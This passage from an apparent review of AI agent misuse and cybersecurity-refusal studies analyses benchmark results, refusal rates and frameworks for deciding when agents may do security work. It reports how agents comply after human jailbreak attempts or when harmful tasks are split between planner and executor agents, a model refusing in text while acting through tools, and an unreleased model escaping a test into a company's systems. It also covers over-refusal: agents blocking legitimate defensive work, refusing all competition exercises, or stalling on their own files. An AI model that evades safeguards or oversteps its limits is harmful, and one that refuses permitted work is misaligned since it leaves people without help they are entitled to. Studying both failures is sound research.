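The idea suits the problem, but the published scores are inconsistent with the published completion rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 53 harmless tasks and 19 harmful ones, so it completed both tasks in at most 19 pairs and its score should be at least 64%, but the study reports 55.0%. The score also counts every failure on a harmful task as safe behavior. Llama 3.2 90B scored 34.0%, slightly above GPT-4o's 31.7%, although it refused less than half as often.

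The cybercrime category covers phishing and the misuse of personal information as well as malware, so there is no separate rate for malware. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 63% of the handwritten cybercrime tasks but 40% of the AI-drafted ones. In an adversarial version of the tasks that left the agent with less work to do, it refused 26 of the 50 cybercrime tasks, compared with 27 before, but completed 12 instead of 3. Most of the increase came from tasks that the agent had previously failed because it navigated poorly, not because it refused.

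Human reviewers read Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs on the handwritten tasks and found that it had refused 18.8% immediately and another 45.1% after starting work. The researchers then picked 49 tasks that the model had refused and gave a person up to three adversarial attempts at each. The person got the agent to comply on all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts.

### Desktops

A desktop agent can work through a terminal, or it can view screenshots and move a mouse. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They wrote 52 harmful tasks for an isolated Linux computer, in categories such as stealing credentials, disrupting the system and hiding evidence. After each attempt, code checked the state of the machine, for example whether a firewall was off. A failed task counted as a refusal only if the agent explicitly declined it.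 Each agent had one try at each task, with up to 15 steps.

| Model | Refused, terminal | Completed, terminal | Refused, screen | Completed, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 42.3% | 59.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 57.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.2% | 53.8% | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 51.9% | 61.5% | 17.3% |
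| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 84.6% | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.9% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.6% | 65.4% | 23.1% | 17.3% |

GPT-4o completed none of the tasks when working through the screen, but this doesn't show that it was safe. It refused only 11.5% of them and failed at the rest, and with a terminal it completed 57.7%. Agents working through the screen often opened an unrelated program and could not get back. Claude 4 Sonnet also completed none, which is harder to explain because its predecessor completed 53.8% the same way. The newer model may have had trouble with the format the test requires for mouse actions. The terminal results matter more for malware, because a person who wants an agent to build and upload a program has no reason to make it work through the screen.

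The researchers also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the tasks to do in the terminal. It refused none of them and completed 82.7%. The approximation from the website test gives an expected completion rate of 57.2% for the harmful versions (0.692 × 82.7%), close to the measured 59.6%. As with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the websites, refusals account for most of the gap between the completion rates for harmful and harmless tasks.

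Tian and colleagues conclude that newer models are riskier than older ones, but the differences were small when models used a terminal. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed three more tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed four more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the 52 tasks was run only once, so chance could produce differences of that size. The increases were much larger when models worked through the screen, but these reflect better mouse control at least as much as any change in willingness. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far more often on the screen than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

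OS-Harm, a benchmark that Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues published in 2025, has 150 desktop tasks covering deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. Ding and colleagues ran it on newer agents and found harmful outcomes in 9.0% of tasks for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two small open-weight agents reached 37.3% and 40.7%, even with an added instruction to refuse harmful actions. These results suggest the Claude models seldom cause obvious harm on a desktop. But the rates pool all three kinds of task and don't separate refusals from failed attempts, so a model could reach 9% by refusing nearly all misuse and falling for some injections, or by resisting nearly all injections and complying with some misuse.

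### Phones, and whether cheap tests predict real ones

Tests on real devices are slow, because someone has to restore the phone and the apps after every run. Sun and colleagues therefore compared three ways of testing phone agents on harmful requests, all written in plain language without jailbreaks:

- In the single-step test, the agent sees a phone's home screen and a request, and the researchers record only its first response. This test has 1,381 requests.
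- In the trajectory test, the agent goes through recorded screens and has to predict each next action of a person who completed the task. It fails at the first mismatch. This test has 144 tasks.
- In the device test, the agent operates a real phone with commercial apps. Five agents attempted the same 50 tasks. A person approved every action and blocked the final harmful one, such as pressing "send".

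The researchers chose the 50 device tasks at random from the 144, which come from the 1,381. They identified refusals by searching the agent's closing message for refusal phrases, and found no errors in the 200 cases they checked by hand. A human judge decided whether the agent had completed each device task.

| Model | Refused, single step | Refused, trajectory | Completed, trajectory | Refused, device | Completed, device |
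|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 6.3% | 76.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 15.3% | 34.0% | – | – |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 20.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 4.9% | 39.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2% | 2.8% | 53.5% | – | – |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% | 0.0% | 96.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
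| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% | – | – |

The single-step and trajectory tests rank the five agents by refusal in the same order as the device test, but they are much worse at predicting the refusal rates. GPT-5.4 refused twice as often on a phone as in either of these tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about three times as often. The single-step test cannot detect a refusal at a later step. The trajectory test ends at the first unexpected tap, so it also misses any refusal that would have come after it.

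Sun and colleagues report that the trajectory and device tests agreed on whether the agent refused in 89.6% of 250 runs. Two of the five agents raised this figure because they never refused in either test, so the tests were certain to agree on their 100 runs. In the other 150 runs, the tests disagreed 26 times, an agreement rate of 83%.

The trajectory test is a poor substitute for real phones when measuring completion. In 113 of the 250 runs, the agent succeeded on the phone after the trajectory test had recorded a failure without a refusal. The test therefore missed about two-thirds of the agents' 172 successes on phones. Most tasks can be done in several ways, but the test accepts only the recorded one. The researchers reasonably call its completion rate a conservative lower bound. They also say that the two tests put the models in the same order, but this holds only for refusal. AutoGLM-Phone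 completed the most tasks on real phones but ranked third of the five models in the trajectory test, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B ranked first in the trajectory test and joint third on real phones.

None of the study's six categories covers malware. The closest is fraud, because scammers also have to post messages and send strangers to an outside link or contact. In the single-step test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 1.4% of the fraud requests and 7.2% of the requests for harassment and abuse, while Seed-2.0-Pro refused 2.8% and 11.5%. GPT-5.4 was an exception, refusing 41.7% of the fraud requests. In the trajectory test, fraud had the highest completion rate for almost every agent, reaching 52.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An advertisement for infected software would probably look as ordinary to an agent as one for nonexistent concert tickets.

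Many of the agents complied with requests that the same models could identify as harmful. When asked only whether a task was harmful, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly flagged 93.1% of the misuse tasks, but as an agent it refused 2.2% of requests. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B flagged 68.8% of the misuse tasks and none of 144 harmless ones, but refused no requests as an agent. Making these models safer therefore depends more on getting them to apply what they can already recognise than on teaching them what is harmful.

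GUI-Owl-1.5-8B took an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Someone could use it to post the same message a thousand times without needing an account that an AI company could ban. The apps' spam defences would still apply, but the study did not test whether they would block accounts run by agents.

### Malware run for an innocent user

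Ding and colleagues tested agents on 32 malware tasks, in which following an innocent request leads the agent to install or run a malicious program. The agents worked on a virtual Linux desktop and attempted each task three times. GPT-4o judged each run against a written description of the harmful outcome. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, its judgments agreed with those of human experts on 31 of the 32 malware tasks.

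| Agent | Refused in all three runs | Harmful in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 50.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Counting a task as harmful if any of three runs goes wrong raises the rates. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate in a single run would be 9% if it went wrong only once on each of its nine harmful tasks, and 28% if it went wrong every time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the range is 17% to 50%. Either model's rate would be alarming for an office that lets an agent handle its email, but the researchers designed every task to contain a danger, so the rates do not show how often an ordinary user's agent would run malware.

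Training a model to refuse malicious requests does not address this problem, because there is no malicious request. These agents belong to the victims. They help a malicious program reach more people, and its maker may not have used AI. Examining a file before running it does help, and Claude 4.5 Opus did this more often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers also found that when the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. In the website test, by contrast, most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals came after it had begun the task, and in the phone test, runs on a device produced many more refusals than the first step alone.

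A model that refuses a harmful task on its own may carry it out when the work is divided between agents. Ding and colleagues tested a system in which one model plans the work and another carries out the steps. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles, the share of malware tasks with a harmful run rose from 50.0%, when the model worked alone, to 78.1%. One explanation is that the model carrying out the steps receives short instructions without the overall purpose, which makes the danger harder to detect. To test this, the researchers took 43 tasks from across the benchmark that the model had refused on its own but not within such a system. The model caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original instruction again, and in 79.1% when given the list of steps instead.

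### Unable or unwilling

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) scored intention and completion separately in *RiOSWorld*, a set of 492 risky tasks on a virtual desktop. GPT-4o judged from the agent's stated reasoning and actions whether it intended the risky action, and code checked whether it succeeded. Across ten models, agents showed a risky intention in 84.9% of tasks and completed the risky action in 59.6%. The gap was widest for social media, where agents tried to publish biased or false posts in 87.7% of cases and succeeded in 21.5%, so the completion rate alone might make the models look restrained.

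The study wrongly reports that 64.59% of the agents with a risky intention failed to act on it. This contradicts its own totals. If 84.9% of runs had the intention and 59.6% reached the outcome, between 30% and 48% of the intended actions failed. The overall rates also need careful interpretation, because the researchers favoured tasks that often went wrong in trials and made the risky outcome easier to trigger in some of them. About half of the tasks involve dangers such as phishing sites rather than risky requests, and even the risky requests include careless ones from users who mean no harm.

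Agents' inability to complete tasks limits misuse much less than it did when most of these tests appeared. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks in the original evaluation of OSWorld, the virtual desktop on which several of these safety tests run. By July 2026, leading agents completed more than 85% of a revised version, above the human baseline. Longer tasks remain difficult, and the best agent fully completed 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person about 1.6 hours. But posting a message or uploading a file is a short task, and the phone agents of 2026 completed 78% to 96% of their harmful tasks when they seldom or never refused.

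The approximation from the website test can be used to estimate roughly how the improvement could affect harmful tasks. If an agent could complete 85% of *SafeArena*'s harmless tasks and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate of 57.6%, it would complete about 36% of the harmful ones, nearly five times the measured 7.6%. If it refused as rarely as Qwen-2-VL-72B, it would complete 84%. If it refused 94.3% of the tasks, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on AgentHarm, it would complete about 5%. These figures are not forecasts, because refusal rates carry over poorly from one test to another. But completion rates from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to the harm that a current agent with the same refusal rate could do.

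A low rate of harmful actions can still be misleading in tests of the newest models. *SEAM* runs 600 everyday scenarios on OSWorld desktops, such as booking a spa session that would be unsafe for the guest, and uses the website's records to determine what the agent did. The tasks do not involve malware, but each harmful version has a matching harmless version. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% to 91.6% for the other general-purpose models.

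GPT-6.1 Sol, set to reason at length, had a harmful rate of 0.2% but completed only 24.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks. It never finished 74.7% of them, mostly because it kept repeating steps until it reached the step limit. With less reasoning, the same model completed 83.6% of the harmless versions and had a harmful rate of 3.6%. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a harmful rate of 0.0% and completed 78.4% of the harmless versions. Its runs nearly always ended before the step limit, but in 20.9% of the harmless cases it stopped without making the booking, so its caution also affected users who had asked for nothing dangerous.

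## Tests of when an agent should refuse security work

AgentHarm leaves out dual-use requests, such as analyzing captured malware, which security defenders make every day. An agent that refuses all dual-use requests can still score well on a list of harmful requests, but it is no help to a hospital trying to remove ransomware.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Tests that measure how often an agent refuses malicious requests should also measure how often it refuses legitimate ones. Legitimate requests are far more common, so even a modest rate of over-refusal affects many people. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 security requests, 100 are malicious, and an agent refuses 95% of those and 12% of the rest. It refuses 95 malicious requests and 1,188 legitimate ones, so 93% of its refusals affect people with a legitimate purpose. This may still be worthwhile if the 95 malicious requests would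 have led to great damage, but neither refusal rate measures damage.

Defenders have to attack their own systems, so a rule that allows defence and forbids attack does not solve the problem. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on refusals, Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, explains that a tester can hardly confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or appear only in a rare configuration.

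Refusals also take several forms. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, sent real questions from a public security forum to eight models in a chat. They sorted the responses into full answers, partial answers that held back the operational detail, refusals written by the model, and blocks by the company's own filter. Of 50 questions whose purpose was unclear, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 30 in full and 10 in part, and the filter blocked the other 10. The model itself wrote no refusals, so a study that counted only those would report a refusal rate of 0%, although one question in five got no answer.

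*Mind the GAP*, a study of six leading models, found cases where a model refused in its text but carried out the forbidden action through tool calls, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

### Claims of permission

The owner's permission distinguishes a security test from a break-in, and an agent usually has only the user's word that permission was given. In an example from *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), a user claims to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test changes to the login system. The agent declines because it cannot verify that Wikipedia has agreed. The researchers consider the refusal correct because they wrote the request in the role of an attacker, but a real Wikipedia engineer who sent the same request could also have been refused.

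When the researchers questioned Claude Opus 4.5 after a task, it sometimes asked to see proof of authorisation. Asking for proof does not help much, because anyone can forge a document, and attackers have already persuaded agents that the work was legitimate testing.

### Sorting requests by target

Jones and colleagues, from Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, propose that an agent should decide mainly by what it is being asked to attack. They sort targets into three categories:

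- **Always refuse:** real systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, where an unauthorised test could cause catastrophic harm.
- **Always allow:** obvious practice targets, such as websites built for hacking competitions.
- **Depends on context:** everything else, which includes most security work.

Before deciding whether to refuse, the agent should examine the target to determine whether it is a real system or a dummy. It should then weigh what it found together with the user's stated purpose.

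To see whether agents behave this way, the researchers wrote 20 challenges, each built around a known type of weakness in a web page. In each main setting, they ran every challenge five times with each of eight models, for 100 runs per model and 800 in total. All the models used the same scaffold, OpenAI's Codex.

Two of the settings use simple dummy pages. In one, the pages are plainly dummies, and the researchers measure the success rate *P*. In the other, the same pages appear under well-known addresses, and they measure the refusal rate *R*. Since the pages are still dummies, the framework treats these refusals as mistakes. The two rates combine into a utility score:

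*U* = *P* × (1 − *R*)

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time and had a utility of 74%, so it succeeded on about 85% of the tasks it didn't refuse (0.74 ÷ 0.87). By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 87%, but it refused so often that its utility was only 13%. Nemotron Super 120B, an open-weight model from Nvidia, refused only 3% of the time but had a utility of 2% because it could do hardly any of the tasks.

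A model that never refuses gets *U* = *P*, the highest utility score its skill allows. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead to a general tendency not to refuse rather than to good judgement about targets. The utility score is therefore of little use without the refusal rate on real targets.

### More refusals for dummies than for real sites

That rate comes from the realistic production setting, where every target belongs to one of the four forbidden sectors, so under the framework the agent should always refuse. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which the researchers cut off a copy of each run after the agent's first look at the site and asked the model whether the site was real.

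| Model | Refused, dummy pages | Utility | Refused, realistic setting | Identified the site as real, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 5% or less | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 0% | 21% | 98% |
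| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | 5% or less | 73% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 5% or less | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every run on the dummy pages under well-known web addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cited the US law against computer fraud and the fact that the address belonged to a real website. In the realistic setting, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of runs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused none.

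An agent that followed the framework perfectly would refuse 0% of the dummies and 100% of the real targets, a difference of +100 points. GPT-5.2's difference is −38 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is −100. Only Nemotron Super 120B could have a difference above zero, of at most two points.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the models judged surface features of the request instead of the target. The wording of the tasks also differed between the settings, so the realism of the sites may not be the only cause. Most of the models usually identified a real site correctly when asked, so failure to recognise one explains only part of the result. The phone agents described earlier had a similar gap between what they could recognise and what they refused.

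The agent checked the target and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of the 800 runs in the realistic setting. GPT-5.2 accounted for 13 of these and GPT-5.1 Codex for three. Based on the published figures, there were between 85 and 98 refusals in total, so about four in five came without a check. Refusing without a check still protects the target in this test, but an agent that does this will also refuse someone who is testing a dummy target.

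The researchers added nine challenges on unmodified public websites, where the agent could look at a feature and write a plan for testing it but not attack it. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of these runs, Nemotron Super 120B refused 4%, and the other six models refused none. Asking for a plan is milder than asking for an attack, but a person or a more compliant model could carry out the plan. When the models were asked afterwards why they had helped, 69% of their explanations included a defensive purpose that the request had not mentioned.

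The abstract of *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a refusal rate of 0% for six of the eight models, but only three models never refused in the realistic setting. The planning results above probably explain the discrepancy.

### Problems with the framework

Jones and colleagues chose the forbidden sectors because attacks on them could cause physical harm or large-scale disruption, and they offer the list as a starting point. However, a target's sector is a rough guide to the harm an attack would do. One challenge involves an airport's parking reservations, where a break-in would expose customers' details but not ground flights. The list omits banks, telephone networks and the makers of widely used software, although an attack on one of them could affect millions of people.

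A rule that agents must always refuse also applies to the sectors' own defenders. Hospitals and power companies need security tests at least as much as other organisations, but under such a rule they must use other tools unless an AI company verifies their identity and gives them special access.

The benchmark also leaves out the hardest cases, those with context-dependent targets, although the researchers put most security work in that category. All 20 of its targets belong to forbidden sectors. Twelve belong to the power grid, and six of those 12 challenges concern a single power plant's website. Checking the target would not settle a context-dependent case, because it can establish that a website belongs to a real shop but not whether the shop has asked for a test.

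The study covers only weaknesses in websites, so it applies to malware distribution only by analogy. Examining a file before uploading it would correspond to checking a target before testing it. A website's owner can agree to a test, but strangers who download a program under a false description have not agreed to anything, so no claim of authorisation could justify a request to upload it. An agent that knows what the file contains may therefore find the last step of malware distribution easier to judge than a web test. The earlier steps remain ambiguous because they also have legitimate uses.

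### How often models refuse defenders

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, measured the opposite error, refusing legitimate requests. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The study tested three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on single chat messages without tools.

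The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system more secure, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to an incident. Requests to analyse logs seldom sound like an attack, and the models refused none of them.

Requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as those that did not (30.5% against 11.2%). Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted the requests by keyword and did not match them in pairs, so a request about an exploit may differ from one about a firewall in more than vocabulary.

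Their analysis suggests that the words affect refusals less than the ratio implies. They trained simple programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole text scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to a request's overall resemblance to harmful ones rather than to a list of forbidden words.

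In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) concludes that mentioning authorisation makes refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned it, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Removing the mention from those requests lowered their refusal rate to 13.7%.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The published percentages imply that only about 130 requests mentioned authorisation, so the fall amounts to ten or eleven refusals. The researchers describe rewriting requests that the models had refused. If they reran only those, the refusal rate could only fall, because a second attempt could turn a refusal into an answer. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack words and a mention of authorisation, appears to rest on about ten requests. The study does support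 a more modest claim, that these models were not visibly more willing to help defenders who stated their role.

The overall rate depends on a program that searched the answers for typical phrases of refusal. It counted some answers that contained a warning but also helped. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they classified 35% as refusals, while the program flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues infer that their rates are upper bounds, but this does not follow. The reported agreement implies that people confirmed 65 of the 100 flagged answers and found five refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. Unflagged answers are about seven times as common in the full data. If the same error rates held there, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out:

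0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5% ≈ 12.3%

Five missed refusals are too few for a precise correction. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 12.2%, and the rates for particular tasks are even less certain.

### Newer models

In a chat, newer models rarely refuse a plainly legitimate question. Yang, Hong and colleagues report that eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, fully answered 199 of 200 such requests (25 questions put to each model). The same models also fully answered 102 of 200 requests that security experts had classed as high-risk. The questions came from a public forum, and the researchers did not test whether the answers worked, which makes the high-risk result less alarming. Still, the results suggest that these models err more often by helping too much than too little.

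Some agents from the same period refused hacking exercises that the framework of Jones and colleagues would always allow. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents a terminal and 39 exercises from hacking competitions, running each one three times in an isolated environment. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. GPT-5.5 refused seven and solved 94.1% of the exercises, while the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none and solved 86.4%.

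The same agents also searched security logs to investigate two recorded attacks, one of which was a ransomware infection. Here Claude Fable 5 refused in five of 93 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. As in the Scale AI study, the models accepted work on logs and refused work that looked like an attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 runs of the competition exercises (9.4%), which were all the runs it did not refuse. After the researchers' account passed an identity check by OpenAI, the success rate was 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to the check, because the runs were done at different times and the model's score on the log investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. But the later result shows that lack of skill was not the main reason for the low success rate before the check.

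A case from July 2026 shows what over-refusal can look like in practice. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. When Hugging Face's staff asked a commercial model to help analyse the intrusion, it refused. They turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

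In a second, more ordinary case, a developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*. Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits research on systems that the user owns or operates, but the safeguards could not easily check whether he owned the project. This is one person's account, and he did not say which Claude model he had used.

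In the third case, an agent suspected malware where there was none. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted code that needed a malware audit. It refused to edit them and made no progress on the task. The same suspicion could be useful to an agent that had received an infected file.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals now favour attackers. He works for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products. He writes that attackers can choose an open-weight model that does not refuse, while most defenders depend on commercial models and lose time when those decline. DeepSeek v4 Flash's results support him on the quality of open-weight models, at least in competition exercises. But defenders can use these models too, as Hugging Face did, if they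 have the staff and equipment. Refusals may also still stop casual wrongdoers who would not take the trouble to set up an open-weight model, so Bianco's argument is stronger for skilled attackers than for novices.

### Judging the content or checking a signature

If an agent cannot verify who is asking, it could ignore the question and judge only the work. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose this. They found that three leading models refused a set of actions under one introduction and carried out the same actions under another. Their framework disregards the stated purpose and rates each request on five properties:

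- how much of an attack the agent would perform
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the work requires
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for it

A company can then set its own rule. The strictest example allows a request only if the potential harm is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. For malware, this approach would distinguish explaining a captured sample, which can help many defenders, from publishing a working program under a false description, which helps none. It would also refuse some honest testers, because a realistic attack on their own network has the same technical content as a real one. Experts' ratings also vary. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can miss an attacker who divides the work into harmless-looking parts, because it rates each request separately.

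Dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, takes the opposite approach and tries to make permission something that software can check. The client signs a digital grant that lists the permitted targets, actions and dates. Software outside the model compares every action with the grant, so nothing the user or the model writes during the job can widen it. In simplified form, the rule is:

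action allowed = valid signature AND within the dates AND target and action listed in the grant

Dos Santos tested the idea in a program he had developed. It rejected grants that had been altered or signed with the wrong key, and it flagged expired ones. But when a job's main target was outside the grant, the program still began gathering information about that target. He therefore rates the program as only partly meeting the requirement.

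Even a flawless version would not settle who vouches for the signature. The current version uses a shared secret key, which proves only that the signer holds the key. Dos Santos recommends a private key that stays with the client, but someone would still have to confirm that the client owns the systems listed in the grant. The design also depends on an honest operator who wants to stay within the agreed limits, since an attacker can run an open-weight model in a private scaffold that requires no grant.

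## Pre-release tests and safeguards around the model

AI companies test their models for misuse before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies each new model. These tests cover newer models than most academic studies do. Companies also add protections outside the model, so a malicious request may fail even if the model would accept it.

### Refusal rates in system cards

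Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model, released in September 2026. Fable is available to everyone and has added safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only approved people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the November upgrade.

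In one of the September tests, Anthropic gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, for example to create malware or software that secretly monitors someone, and 61 permitted ones, for example to test a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times, with the usual tools and system prompt but without the added safeguards. In a second test, Anthropic gave the model a computer to operate and 112 harmful tasks, which involved surveillance, making and distributing harmful content, or large-scale abuse.

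| Model | System card | Refused, malicious coding | Helped, permitted coding | Refused, malicious computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 83.3% | 93.8% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 96.7% | 92.8% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
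| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |

The April figures come from *Claude Code*, an outside summary of the results for Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5.1 refused about 551 of the 610 malicious coding runs. The card does not show how the remaining 59 or so were distributed across requests. If they all came from six requests, the model refused the other 55 every time. If the model was equally likely to accept any request, a user who sent the same one ten times would have about a 64% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.903¹⁰). The average refusal rate is the same in both cases, but a persistent attacker would do much better in the second.

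Small differences between models are also hard to interpret, and whether Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 is more cautious depends on the test. Opus 5 refused about 41 fewer coding runs than Mythos 5.1, but as few as five requests could account for the difference. On the computer tasks, Opus 5 refused more often, 105 of 112 compared with 96 for Mythos 5.1. A separate audit of the models' behaviour found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

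According to the April summary, Mythos Preview refused newly added requests for ransomware that earlier models had accepted. Mythos 5's refusal rate for malicious requests was six percentage points lower than Mythos Preview's, and its rate of helping with permitted requests was six points higher. Anthropic revised the test between the two models' system cards, which may explain part of the change. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in Sonnet 5, which refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declines more legitimate ones.

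The September card gives examples of the coding requests but no separate refusal rate for malware. It does not explain how Anthropic identified refusals or report whether the code from the other runs worked. The computer tasks have no harmless counterparts. Anthropic ran both tests without Fable's added safeguards and reports no results with them, so neither test measures the protection around the product that most customers use.

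A chat test in seven languages measured the effect of adding the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website. The prompt raised the share of harmful requests to which Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response from 94.67% to 99.53%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. Most of the test's 16 policy areas have nothing to do with malware, and developers who connect to the model directly do not get this prompt.

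OpenAI's results are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "safe completions", including a separate category for agents. The test is whether the answer is safe, so a response can pass without being a refusal if it helps in general terms and leaves out the dangerous details. In its overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but does not quantify the improvement. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The same request may therefore get different answers from different accounts, so a single refusal rate could not describe the model's behavior.

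OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers cybersecurity capabilities and safeguards in separate sections. This is useful because a model can become more capable at cybersecurity tasks while becoming less likely to help an attacker.

### Malicious code and working code

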